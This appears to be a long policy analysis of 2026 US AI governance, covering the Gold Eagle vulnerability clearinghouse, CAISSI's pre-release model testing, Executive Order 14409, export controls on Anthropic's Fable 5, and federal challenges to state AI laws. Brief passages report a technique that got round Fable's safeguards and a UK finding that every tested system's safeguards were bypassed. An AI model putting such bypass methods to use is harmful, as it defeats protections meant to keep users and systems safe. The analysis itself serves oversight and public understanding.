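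The change makes CISA more clearly accountable for its own cases, since it can no longer blame a contractor's platform for losing one. It also creates a new way for reports to be missed, because a researcher who uses the old portal out of habit may wrongly assume that CISA will act. CISA also still needs people to read the reports it receives.

### Objections to the Treasury's role

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that coordination depends on trust, which researchers and software makers have built over decades with CERT/CC and through working relationships with CISA. Moussouris said Treasury "has neither the coordination mission nor those ..."

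The Treasury is the lead federal agency for protecting the financial sector, so it has working relationships with banks on cyber threats. Large banks were also among the first companies to use Mythos, which is one reason for giving the Treasury the job. In the launch statement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke mainly of safeguarding financial institutions. But officials said Gold Eagle would concentrate on open-source software. Banks are important users of that software, but the clearinghouse needs the cooperation of the volunteers who write and maintain it, and they have no particular reason to know anyone at the Treasury.

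Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, objected that Congress had already assigned CISA the job of raising awareness of software flaws. He would restaff the agency and rebuild its partnerships instead of creating something new. The disclosure statute supports part of this argument. It gives CISA the power to receive reports and allows, but does not require, Homeland Security to set procedures. Nothing in the provisions CISA cites forbids another department from helping. The president could probably have put CISA in charge without a new law. According to CyberScoop, CISA took part in a months-long effort to find and fix affected software after hackers exploited Log4j, a widely used open-source logging tool, in 2021.

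Stamos also doubts that the government needs to step in at all, given how well private companies are doing. The Linux Foundation has created a programme called Akrites with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and others. IBM and Red Hat have launched Lightwell, and Chainguard has Athena, whose partners include Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, also thought it unclear why the government needed a separate clearinghouse when it could have given existing ones more resources.

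Capacity is the more practical worry. Moussouris said that CERT/CC lacked the funding for enough analysts to run a programme of this size, and without more money reports could wait weeks or months. Paul Ruggiero, a senior editor at the SEI, said that VINCE would use automation and AI to analyse and rank reports before passing them to CERT/CC. If the software discards enough bad reports, the same analysts could keep up, as in the example of the 150 daily reports. But neither gave the number of analysts or the number of reports they expected, so it is unclear which of them is right.

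The clearinghouse itself is also short of money. The White House said that Gold Eagle would use the government's existing authorities and resources, so for now the clearinghouse depends on money that agencies already have and on whatever engineering time companies choose to contribute. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Treasury made no request for it for fiscal year 2027, but this is weak evidence of neglect, because the president's budget was already public in May and the order came in June. The department's 2028 request will be a better test of whether it wants the job.

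### What a clearinghouse could usefully do

Some of the critics still saw a use for Gold Eagle. Moussouris thought that validating reports, removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected would be valuable if the government did it well. Lorenc saw less value in validation, because organisations using Mythos and similar models have become much better at telling real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. Lorenc thought it more important to tell people about a flaw and what they can do about it. This is a fairly generous view given that Chainguard runs a rival programme, though Lorenc also hopes the programmes will cooperate.

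One advantage the government has over any company is that its intelligence and law enforcement agencies know something about which systems foreign spies and criminal gangs are trying to enter. That knowledge could help a volunteer with two hundred open reports decide which to fix first. CISA is also shifting its focus to priorities, and in September it stopped publishing weekly round-ups of new flaws for that reason, as Geller (2026) reported in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, had called for "ruthless prioritization" at a security conference the month before.

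Coordinating everyone's scanning looks much harder. Moussouris pointed out that researchers around the world will go on scanning whatever they like and reporting directly to maintainers, regardless of the clearinghouse. Moussouris thinks a more realistic aim would be to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans. The Treasury could attempt this without persuading any companies, but it would need other departments to cooperate.

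Gold Eagle also needs companies to share what they find, but a company that tells the government about an unpatched flaw in its own product may fear a lawsuit or an investigation. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that there was little detail about what protection companies would get, and suggested changing the law to give them more.

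The main existing protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some liability and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats and defences. Wiley Rein advised companies to check with lawyers whether it covers everything they might do through Gold Eagle. The act is temporary. At the July launch it was due to lapse at the end of September, and a senior official told reporters that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Congress must have extended it again, because in mid-November *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) said it would expire the following month. Only Congress can renew the act, so more hiring at the Treasury would not solve this problem.

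### CISA's lost staff

When critics complained that the Treasury lacked experience, CISA replied that it was helping to run the clearinghouse. How much this should reassure them depends on the condition of CISA.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The president's budget for the following year proposed cutting up to $707 million more and as many as 766 full-time jobs. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the administration had forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials and that the agency had been without a Senate-confirmed leader since the president took office. CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. It also missed the first round of government access to Mythos,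 which included other agencies.

An industry source told Axios that companies now found it harder to know whom at CISA to share information with. This may matter as much as the headcount, because a new employee can learn to read vulnerability reports fairly quickly but needs years to become the person a software company calls in an emergency.

CISA also shows signs of recovery. Andersen told employees that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people for critical roles, though that would replace only about three in ten of the more than a thousand who had left. Cybersecurity Dive reported that, after the president signed the June order, Andersen insisted CISA was ready to take a leading part in carrying it out. But some experts had doubted how well CISA protected critical infrastructure even before the cuts, so restoring its old staff might not be enough.

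The cuts complicate the argument that the president simply picked the wrong agency. By June 2026 the government could choose between a department with little experience of coordinating disclosure and an agency that had done this work but had lost many of the people who did it. Thompson's point about officials who plead a lack of options applies here, because the administration making the choice had itself created much of the problem.

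### The autumn task force

On 4 October President Trump announced another body to deal with the same companies, a "Super Intelligence Force" headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry (2026), *Trump unveils AI task force*. ("Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI.) Its job is to coordinate the federal government's engagement with critical infrastructure organisations, AI firms and civil society groups. It had formally adopted a charter by mid-October, according to Gold (2026), *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

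The announcement did not mention CISA, as *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) pointed out the next day. A month later, the agency was still missing from public discussion of the group. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) warned that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. CISA may be contributing out of public view, and it keeps its legal powers. But the operators of water systems and power grids now have another government body to deal with, whose two leaders come from intelligence and consumer protection.

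In November the task force discussed how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered cyberattacks, Constantin reports. This is close to CISA's job, since Congress told the agency in 2022 to write a rule requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents. Gold Eagle handles flaws that no one has exploited yet, while attacks already under way should be reported through separate incident channels. A small utility that discovers a flaw when someone exploits it could reasonably be unsure whom to tell first.

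### Results and the Treasury breach

The government has said little about what Gold Eagle has achieved. The White House's launch statement doesn't include the number of reports received or flaws patched, and neither do the published accounts of CISA's August fact sheet. The September move to VINCE-NT is a change of system and doesn't show how many flaws have been fixed. In August, Moussouris urged the Treasury to establish a baseline at once, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". A useful baseline would include the time from a report's arrival to its first review, and from review to patch. Counting reports alone would reward the clearinghouse for receiving more of them, which will happen anyway because of AI.

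In late November, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which collects financial information to help catch money launderers, took some of its systems offline after an unauthorised user gained access to part of them. Bracken (2026) reported the breach on 1 December in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* and did not suggest that it involved Gold Eagle. The clearinghouse receives its reports through separate systems, so the breach is not evidence that anyone stole a list of unpatched flaws. The CIA and the FBI also had recent breaches, so it is hard to argue that the Treasury is unusually careless.

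The November breach makes an earlier warning more concrete. Moussouris had called a central store of unpatched flaws "a juicy target", because a hacker who got in would not have to attack a thousand software projects one by one. The Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern about gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems. Officials said in July that they were still creating a way to share flaws with the people who needed them without leaks. A software maker deciding whether to send in an unpatched flaw will probably think about the breach, even if the two systems have nothing in common.

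The breach also drew attention from Congress, which can demand explanations that a researcher cannot. At a House Financial Services Committee hearing on 1 December, the committee's senior Democrat, Maxine Waters, criticised the Treasury over the breach and promised that from January Congress would no longer "turn a blind eye to cyber threats". That committee oversees much of the Treasury's work, while the homeland security committees oversee CISA. A member asking why a report of a water-pump flaw went unread would need answers from both departments.

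## Testing frontier models for the US government

The US Commerce Department's testing centre for advanced AI, which has had three names in three years, tests models before their public release if the developer agrees. Its testers try to find out how much a model could help someone break into computers or make a biological weapon, and how easily a user can get round its safeguards. The developer can use the results to decide what to fix, and the government can use them to decide what to prepare for. The centre has never had the power to delay a release, and in June 2026 the president gave other agencies the lead on testing for hacking ability.

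### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The centre began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory that develops measurement methods and does not regulate anyone. This was reasonable because nobody had a reliable way to measure what a frontier model could do, and a company is more likely to show an unreleased product to scientists than to an agency that can fine it.

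In August 2024 the institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover some frontier developers. Later that year the institute tested models from both companies jointly with its British counterpart.

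For a while the Commerce Department also had some legal authority. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the largest models to report the results of their own safety tests to the department. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement but not the voluntary agreements.

In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A month later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which gave the centre more tasks. It was to lead tests of frontier models, in partnership with their developers, for national security risks, including chemical, biological and cyber ones. It was also to look for security flaws and foreign influence in Chinese models, and to keep the government's tests up to date. The plan told agencies to recruit leading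 AI researchers, but a White House plan cannot appropriate money to pay them.

The centre did at least some of this work. NIST lists an April 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and an agreement with the General Services Administration to support AI evaluation. The centre took its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the autumn of 2026. The change followed an executive order that required the whole executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

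### The centre in late 2026

Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in its 2024 spending law. The allocation is still $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The centre's duties have grown considerably in that time, and so has the number of models worth testing. The centre only partly fits the pattern Montjoy and O'Toole found for unfunded mandates, because it has kept testing, but outsiders can't easily tell how many models it has skipped or how thorough its tests were.

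It has no permanent director either. The administration hired Collin Burns in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Falls, left after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. ABC News calls Falls's departure a resignation, but a letter to the Commerce Department from Representative Ro Khanna (2026) cites public reports that the White House ousted both directors.

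Days after the president signed the June order, officials told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The centre was still supposed to test models and share its findings within the government. According to the same public reports, cited in Khanna's letter, the centre also took down documents about its testing agreements with companies.

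The halt seems to have been only partial. NIST's list of the centre's work includes items on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2, released in mid-June, and GLM-5.3, released in August, as well as joint work with the British institute. So the centre has continued to publish something about Chinese models, although Khanna complained in August that it was refusing to publish findings on how they manipulate content. Reports on American models, which are the ones most Americans use, are harder to find.

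Objections came from both parties. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) argued in a statement that published research from the centre helps American companies build better models and tests. A secret result can help the developer who receives it, but other laboratories cannot check the method or learn from it.

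### What section 3 of the June order requires

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 deals only with AI models' hacking ability. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA sixty days to build a classified benchmark, a set of tests for comparing models. In one test, a model might have to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. The government also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

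The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, CISA and other defence officials. In the Federal Register text, "such a determination" could refer only to the threshold or also to the decision about a particular model, but the NSA makes the final decision on the threshold under either reading.

The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for trade secrets and against leaks. The two sides then together choose "trusted partners", such as banks or power companies, that get the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

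The 30 days come before the release to those partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to several banks on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September, and the public might not get it until November. The order does not specify what happens if the tests need 45 days, or if the testers find something alarming on the last day. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concludes that the developer could apparently release the model anyway. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the president rejected it for fear of slowing innovation.

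Developers may decline to take part because no statute requires it. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly have stopped any attempt to make permits compulsory without a statute. Developers may also have good commercial reasons to stay out, since a month's delay is expensive and the Congressional Research Service notes that companies that join may face more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models.

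The NSA is a sensible choice for the technical work. It breaks into foreign computer systems and helps protect classified American ones, so it can compare a model's hacking techniques with methods that outsiders have never seen. It has largely escaped the staff cuts that hit CISA, although the Brennan Center says a political purge removed its leaders in 2025. It had much less practice persuading companies to hand over unreleased products, which is the other half of the job.

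NIST had that practice, but the order gives it only a consulting role. The lead agencies must consult the Commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, on the benchmark and the framework. The NSA's director need not consult either of them about coverage. According to Gizmodo, some officials told the Wall Street Journal that the order was giving a new group work the centre already did. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* cites reports that some officials wanted the traditional security agencies to handle national security work on AI.

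The lead agencies seem to have brought the centre back in. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that the centre plays a role in the framework for testing models before deployment. Including it would be practical, but a role that depends on other agencies' goodwill is easier to lose than one written into the order.

The order also leaves out biological and chemical weapons. The Action Plan gave the centre the lead on testing for those, so the government has assigned its most experienced hackers to one danger and left the others to an office with $10 million a year and an acting director.

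### Export controls before the tests

On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order and fifty days before the benchmark was due, the government told Anthropic by letter to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that week. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, for a smaller group of users.

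Anthropic switched off both models for everybody. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that blocking only foreigners is hard because many people reach a model through other companies' software instead of logging in themselves. The firm knows of no earlier case in which the United States applied export controls to a particular frontier model.

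The letter came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, so the bureau could apply its controls to Anthropic's staff in California. The bureau did not need the June order because Congress had already given it this power.

The government's reasons are less clear. Amazon had reported a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of the method, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It added that other public models could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. In a different account, which an official gave Axios and Transformer's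 *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* repeats, the administration had already tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to hold the models back, and wanted Fable locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems.

The Commerce Department had a centre that could test models, but the power to block them belonged to a bureau in the same department that had no published test to apply. In its statement, Anthropic said it had worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers on Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, for thousands of hours in total. No published rule required the bureau to look at those tests or specified how they should affect its decision.

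The centre did help end the dispute. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests, to catch the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Claude Fable 5* says that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and that researchers from the centre tested it. The department dropped the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access began to return the next day, 19 days after the letter. For a short time, the bureau's power and the centre's expertise were combined, much as they might be in an ordinary regulator.

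Transformer called the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold, and came after customers had started using the model. The motives were also open to suspicion. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, after the company refused to drop contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a federal judge found the label unconstitutional. The administration's allies deny that this feud influenced the decision.

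Still, the government had some case for acting. If officials really believed foreign hackers could use the model, they could hardly wait fifty days for a benchmark. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is otherwise very critical, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

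### How voluntary the scheme is now

On 26 June, while Anthropic's two models were still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying that the government had asked it to limit the release. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report that the administration cleared OpenAI for a broad launch on 8 July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the limited launch, argued that the order had in practice set up involuntary licensing.

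The threat of a shutdown can lead a developer to join a review that the law does not require. Suppose, with invented figures, that waiting for a review costs a developer $100 million in lost sales, that a forced shutdown would cost $1 billion, and that a review removes the risk of a shutdown. If the developer puts the chance of a shutdown without a review at 2%, its expected loss is $20 million and it should skip the review. If it has just watched a competitor's models go offline and now puts the chance at 20%, its expected loss is $200 million and it should join, even though the order's wording has not changed.

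The threat of export controls gives the testers some of the access that the order could not, but it is a poor substitute for legal authority of their own. An export control restricts who may use a model and does not entitle the NSA to examine one still in development. Review may not protect a company either, since government testers worked on Fable's safeguards before the launch and the bureau still acted. If developers conclude that cooperating does not protect them, the threat will stop getting testers access.

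### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. This was a success by the standard of the earlier counts of federal AI mandates, because the agencies finished a specific product by its 1 August deadline, even though the public has still not seen it.

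The government has classified the benchmark and the threshold, as the order led people to expect. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework itself is unclassified but that the White House has kept it private. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. A small company could therefore be building a covered model without knowing the rules that its biggest competitors reviewed in draft.

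In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that some technical detail should stay secret. She compares this to older export controls, under which the government publishes a threshold, such as the length of an encryption key, but keeps its assessment methods classified. A company can then work out whether the rule applies to it. She also wants a way to appeal and a maximum length for reviews, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a legal power to stop it.

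A public threshold for AI would be harder to write than one for encryption keys. The Biden order set its threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training, which a developer can estimate before training starts. But a developer can substantially improve a model after training without crossing that threshold. A test of hacking ability measures the danger more directly, but the developer cannot know the score until it has spent much of the money. De Mooy would keep both, using a public threshold so that companies know when to expect a review and classified tests to decide what happens next.

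There is also no public list of criteria for choosing trusted partners. De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations had early access by August. These organisations can find and fix weaknesses before hackers get a similar model, so a bank with early access has an advantage over one without it. The Center for American Progress says that without public rules, an administration could give one party's national committee early access before an election and refuse the other.

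In early September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued several agencies for the records. The government soon released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had redacted nearly all the substance, though the pages showed that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer had been involved in the discussions. In early November, Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

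The secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the NSA and its partners can do the job. They may have an excellent benchmark and plenty of testers, or only a short document and a few borrowed staff. A court can at least make the government defend its refusal to release records, which the June order does not do, but a records case cannot establish whether the tests are any good.

### The British comparison

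Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work with an annual budget of around $80 million, based on an ABC News report that the American centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British budget. The American economy is roughly eight times the size of Britain's, so relative to national economy, the British institute's budget is about sixty times as large. This comparison overstates the difference in government spending, because the NSA and other American agencies also test models and their spending is not included in the centre's budget.

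The money has paid for a good deal of technical work. In 2024, the British institute released Inspect, a free toolkit for testing models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that this took much longer on some newer models. Its testers were also among those who tried to break Fable's safeguards before the June launch.

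No British law requires developers to give the institute their models. Companies cooperate partly because good testers find problems they would rather fix before release, so the institute's ability to test well has helped it gain access, though that access remains fragile. As worded, the June letter to Anthropic would have barred the institute's foreign staff, like all other foreigners, from using Fable. Conner (2026) also asks, in *The Many Open Questions*, whether the unpublished American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

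| Body | Power over a release | Capacity | Access to models | Relevant experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | None | $10 million a year | By agreement | Testing unreleased models since 2024 |
| NSA | Decides what is covered; cannot block | Unclear for this task | If the developer takes part | Hacking and cyber defence |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Can restrict foreign access | Unclear for this task | None needed to issue an order | Export controls |
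| UK AI Security Institute | None | About $80 million a year | By agreement | Testing unreleased models since its first year |

Comparing the two institutes is a rough test of whether capacity follows a mandate. The American centre received duties in 2023 and again in 2025, but its budget did not change. The British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, months before the taskforce became the institute, and without any statute giving it a duty to test models. This funding has not led to legal power either. The government said in 2024 that it would seek to put binding requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but the institute still relies on their consent.

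Two cases cannot settle the matter, and a British government with a parliamentary majority can fund a new office much more easily than an American president can, because Congress controls the money. American coal-dust inspectors waited about five years for their money, so the centre may still get more after three years of flat funding. But the flat funding means that the centre has worked through several generations of frontier models on a budget that Congress set before the institute signed its first testing agreement.

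### Closer to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, according to a report by The Information cited by Reuters. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been difficult and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. By November, the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told ABC News anonymously.

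This has some merit, because a testing office deep inside NIST may produce a careful report that nobody with power reads. In June the centre's parent department shut down a model even though the government had helped to test its safeguards, and closer contact with senior officials might have given the test results more weight. Some people also think the president's attention could bring the centre more money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to strengthen the centre.

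Critics fear that officials will change or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope for such institutions is to have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts setting policy. A measurement laboratory is useful largely because people trust its measurements, including people who dislike the government in power. If a model from a company the president favours passes and a rival's fails, outsiders will have little evidence of whether the testers or the politicians decided the result unless the reports are published.

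So far the evidence favours the critics. If Reuters' dates are right, the White House became involved in running the centre around April. Since then, the centre has lost two directors and stopped publishing many of its findings, and Cairncross was reportedly among those who told it to stop. This doesn't prove that anyone altered a test result, and six months is too short for a larger budget to pass through Congress. The White House could make the hopeful view more credible by requesting more money for the centre in its next budget and letting it publish again.

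Informal reporting also makes it harder to know who is in charge. The centre formally answers to the head of NIST and the Commerce secretary, and Khanna sent his questions to the Commerce Department. Budd sent his to Kratsios and Cairncross. Officials in Kratsios's office had already declined to meet GAO's auditors about the government's AI requirements, so moving the centre's leaders there may bring them closer to senior decision-makers but make it harder for Congress's auditors to question them.

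## The 2025 order directing US agencies against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told four federal bodies to act against state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. These are oversight duties only in a loose sense, because they are mostly aimed at state governments' oversight of AI companies. Staff and money mattered less than they do in testing frontier models, since much of the work was legal drafting. The main doubt is whether the agencies had the legal authority to do what the president wanted.

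Under the Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can preempt state AI laws by passing a statute, and an agency can sometimes do so by regulation if Congress has given it that power. Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that a president generally cannot do so by order, and this order doesn't try to. It also directs two White House advisers to prepare a recommendation for a law that would override the states, so its drafters evidently knew the limits.

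The White House order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a statute for three of its five main tasks.

| Body | Task | Due | Statute cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January 2026 | None |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | 47 U.S.C. 902(b), on its communications policy functions |
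| Commerce Department | Attach conditions to remaining broadband grants | 11 March 2026 | 47 U.S.C. 1702(e)–(f), on the grants |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" | 11 March 2026 | 15 U.S.C. 45, on unfair and deceptive practices |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce's list | None |

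### Lawsuits against state laws

The Justice Department was well equipped to challenge state AI laws in court, though it was much less clear that it would win. It has plenty of lawyers and long experience of suing states, and Congress has put the Attorney General in charge of the federal government's litigation. *U.S. Justice Department Forms AI Litigation Task Force to Challenge State Laws* (Werner, 2026) reports that the Attorney General announced the AI Litigation Task Force in a memorandum of 9 January, one day before the deadline.

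The order suggests, among other arguments, that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have inferred that states may not interfere with that trade too much, even where Congress has passed no law. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state generally breaks this rule only if it deliberately favours its own businesses over out-of-state ones, which the best-known state AI laws don't do.

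The administration's best reply relies on an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets courts strike down even a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. A company that sells one model nationwide could argue that complying with fifty sets of rules is such a burden. Bullock doubts this would work. The rule in *Pike* required growers to pack Arizona cantaloupes in Arizona and had nothing to do with safety. To strike down a state AI safety law, a judge would have to reject the legislature's view that the law makes people safer.

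The order also suggests arguing that existing federal regulations already preempt the state laws, but there were few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with. Bullock adds that companies could have brought such cases themselves. As of December 2025, Bullock knew of none against the most notable state AI laws.

The Justice Department's announcement of its intervention in Colorado mentions neither argument. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, and the department moved to join the case on 24 April. The Justice Department (2026) alleged that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in results between groups such as races, but exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity. This was a shrewd choice, because an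 argument based on the Constitution doesn't depend on a federal AI law that conflicts with Colorado's.

Three days later, a magistrate judge paused enforcement until the court rules on xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Colorado's attorney general had joined xAI and the department in asking to suspend the case's deadlines, so the pause was hardly a victory over the state. The judge did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and the state has since revised it.

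The Justice Department may not have needed a task force to join xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law. Its press release quotes the heads of its Civil Rights and Civil Divisions and does not mention a task force. Axios asked whether the case was part of the work on state laws under the order and got no immediate reply (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

The order allows the task force to challenge state laws that Commerce has not listed. The law firm Baker Botts had expected a slower process. According to its *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, any meaningful effect depended on Commerce referring a law, the Justice Department suing, and a court granting an injunction. The task force's freedom to act without the list turned out to matter, because Commerce missed its March deadline. Cooper and Weaver (2026) wrote around May, in *DOJ Joins xAI in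 Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, that the list had still not appeared.

The department then backed xAI in a second case. Minnesota had banned AI "nudification", the creation of realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment. The department filed a statement of interest, a brief giving the government's view of a case between other parties. It argued that the ban went further than federal restrictions and that a patchwork of state rules could hamper the industry. But it did not explicitly ask the judge to block the law, according to Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban*.

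On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. He also found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, called the ruling a defeat for the Justice Department too, although the department was not to blame for xAI's delay. Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, reported that the judge also refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal. However, CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that an appeals court put the law on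 hold. Minnesota cannot enforce the ban for now, but the hold does not settle whether the ban is valid.

In both states, a company had sued before the department got involved. This supports Bullock's point that AI companies can challenge these laws without federal help, although a judge may take an argument more seriously when the United States makes it.

### Broadband money

Commerce had the authority to write its list. The order cites a statute covering the functions of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the department that advises the president on communications policy. A list of disliked laws is advice and has no legal force. Commerce could therefore probably have finished the list on time, and its lateness is not evidence that it lacked authority.

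The order ties federal broadband money to the list. The NTIA runs the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet access. In June 2025 the NTIA withdrew its approval for states to spend their shares on anything except building networks. Bullock cites an estimate that this could leave more than $21 billion, an average of at least $375 million for each of the programme's 56 states and territories. The order told Commerce to make states with listed AI laws ineligible for this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

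The argument against the condition is that Congress set a formula for dividing the fund and never authorized the NTIA to withhold a state's share for unrelated reasons. The order justifies the condition on the ground that conflicting state AI rules threaten broadband projects and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, and a transparency rule for AI developers does seem unlikely to stop anyone from laying cable. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island rejected a similar condition from the Transportation Department, which had required states to help enforce immigration law in return for grants. The court found, among other faults, that the department had exceeded its powers under the grant statutes.

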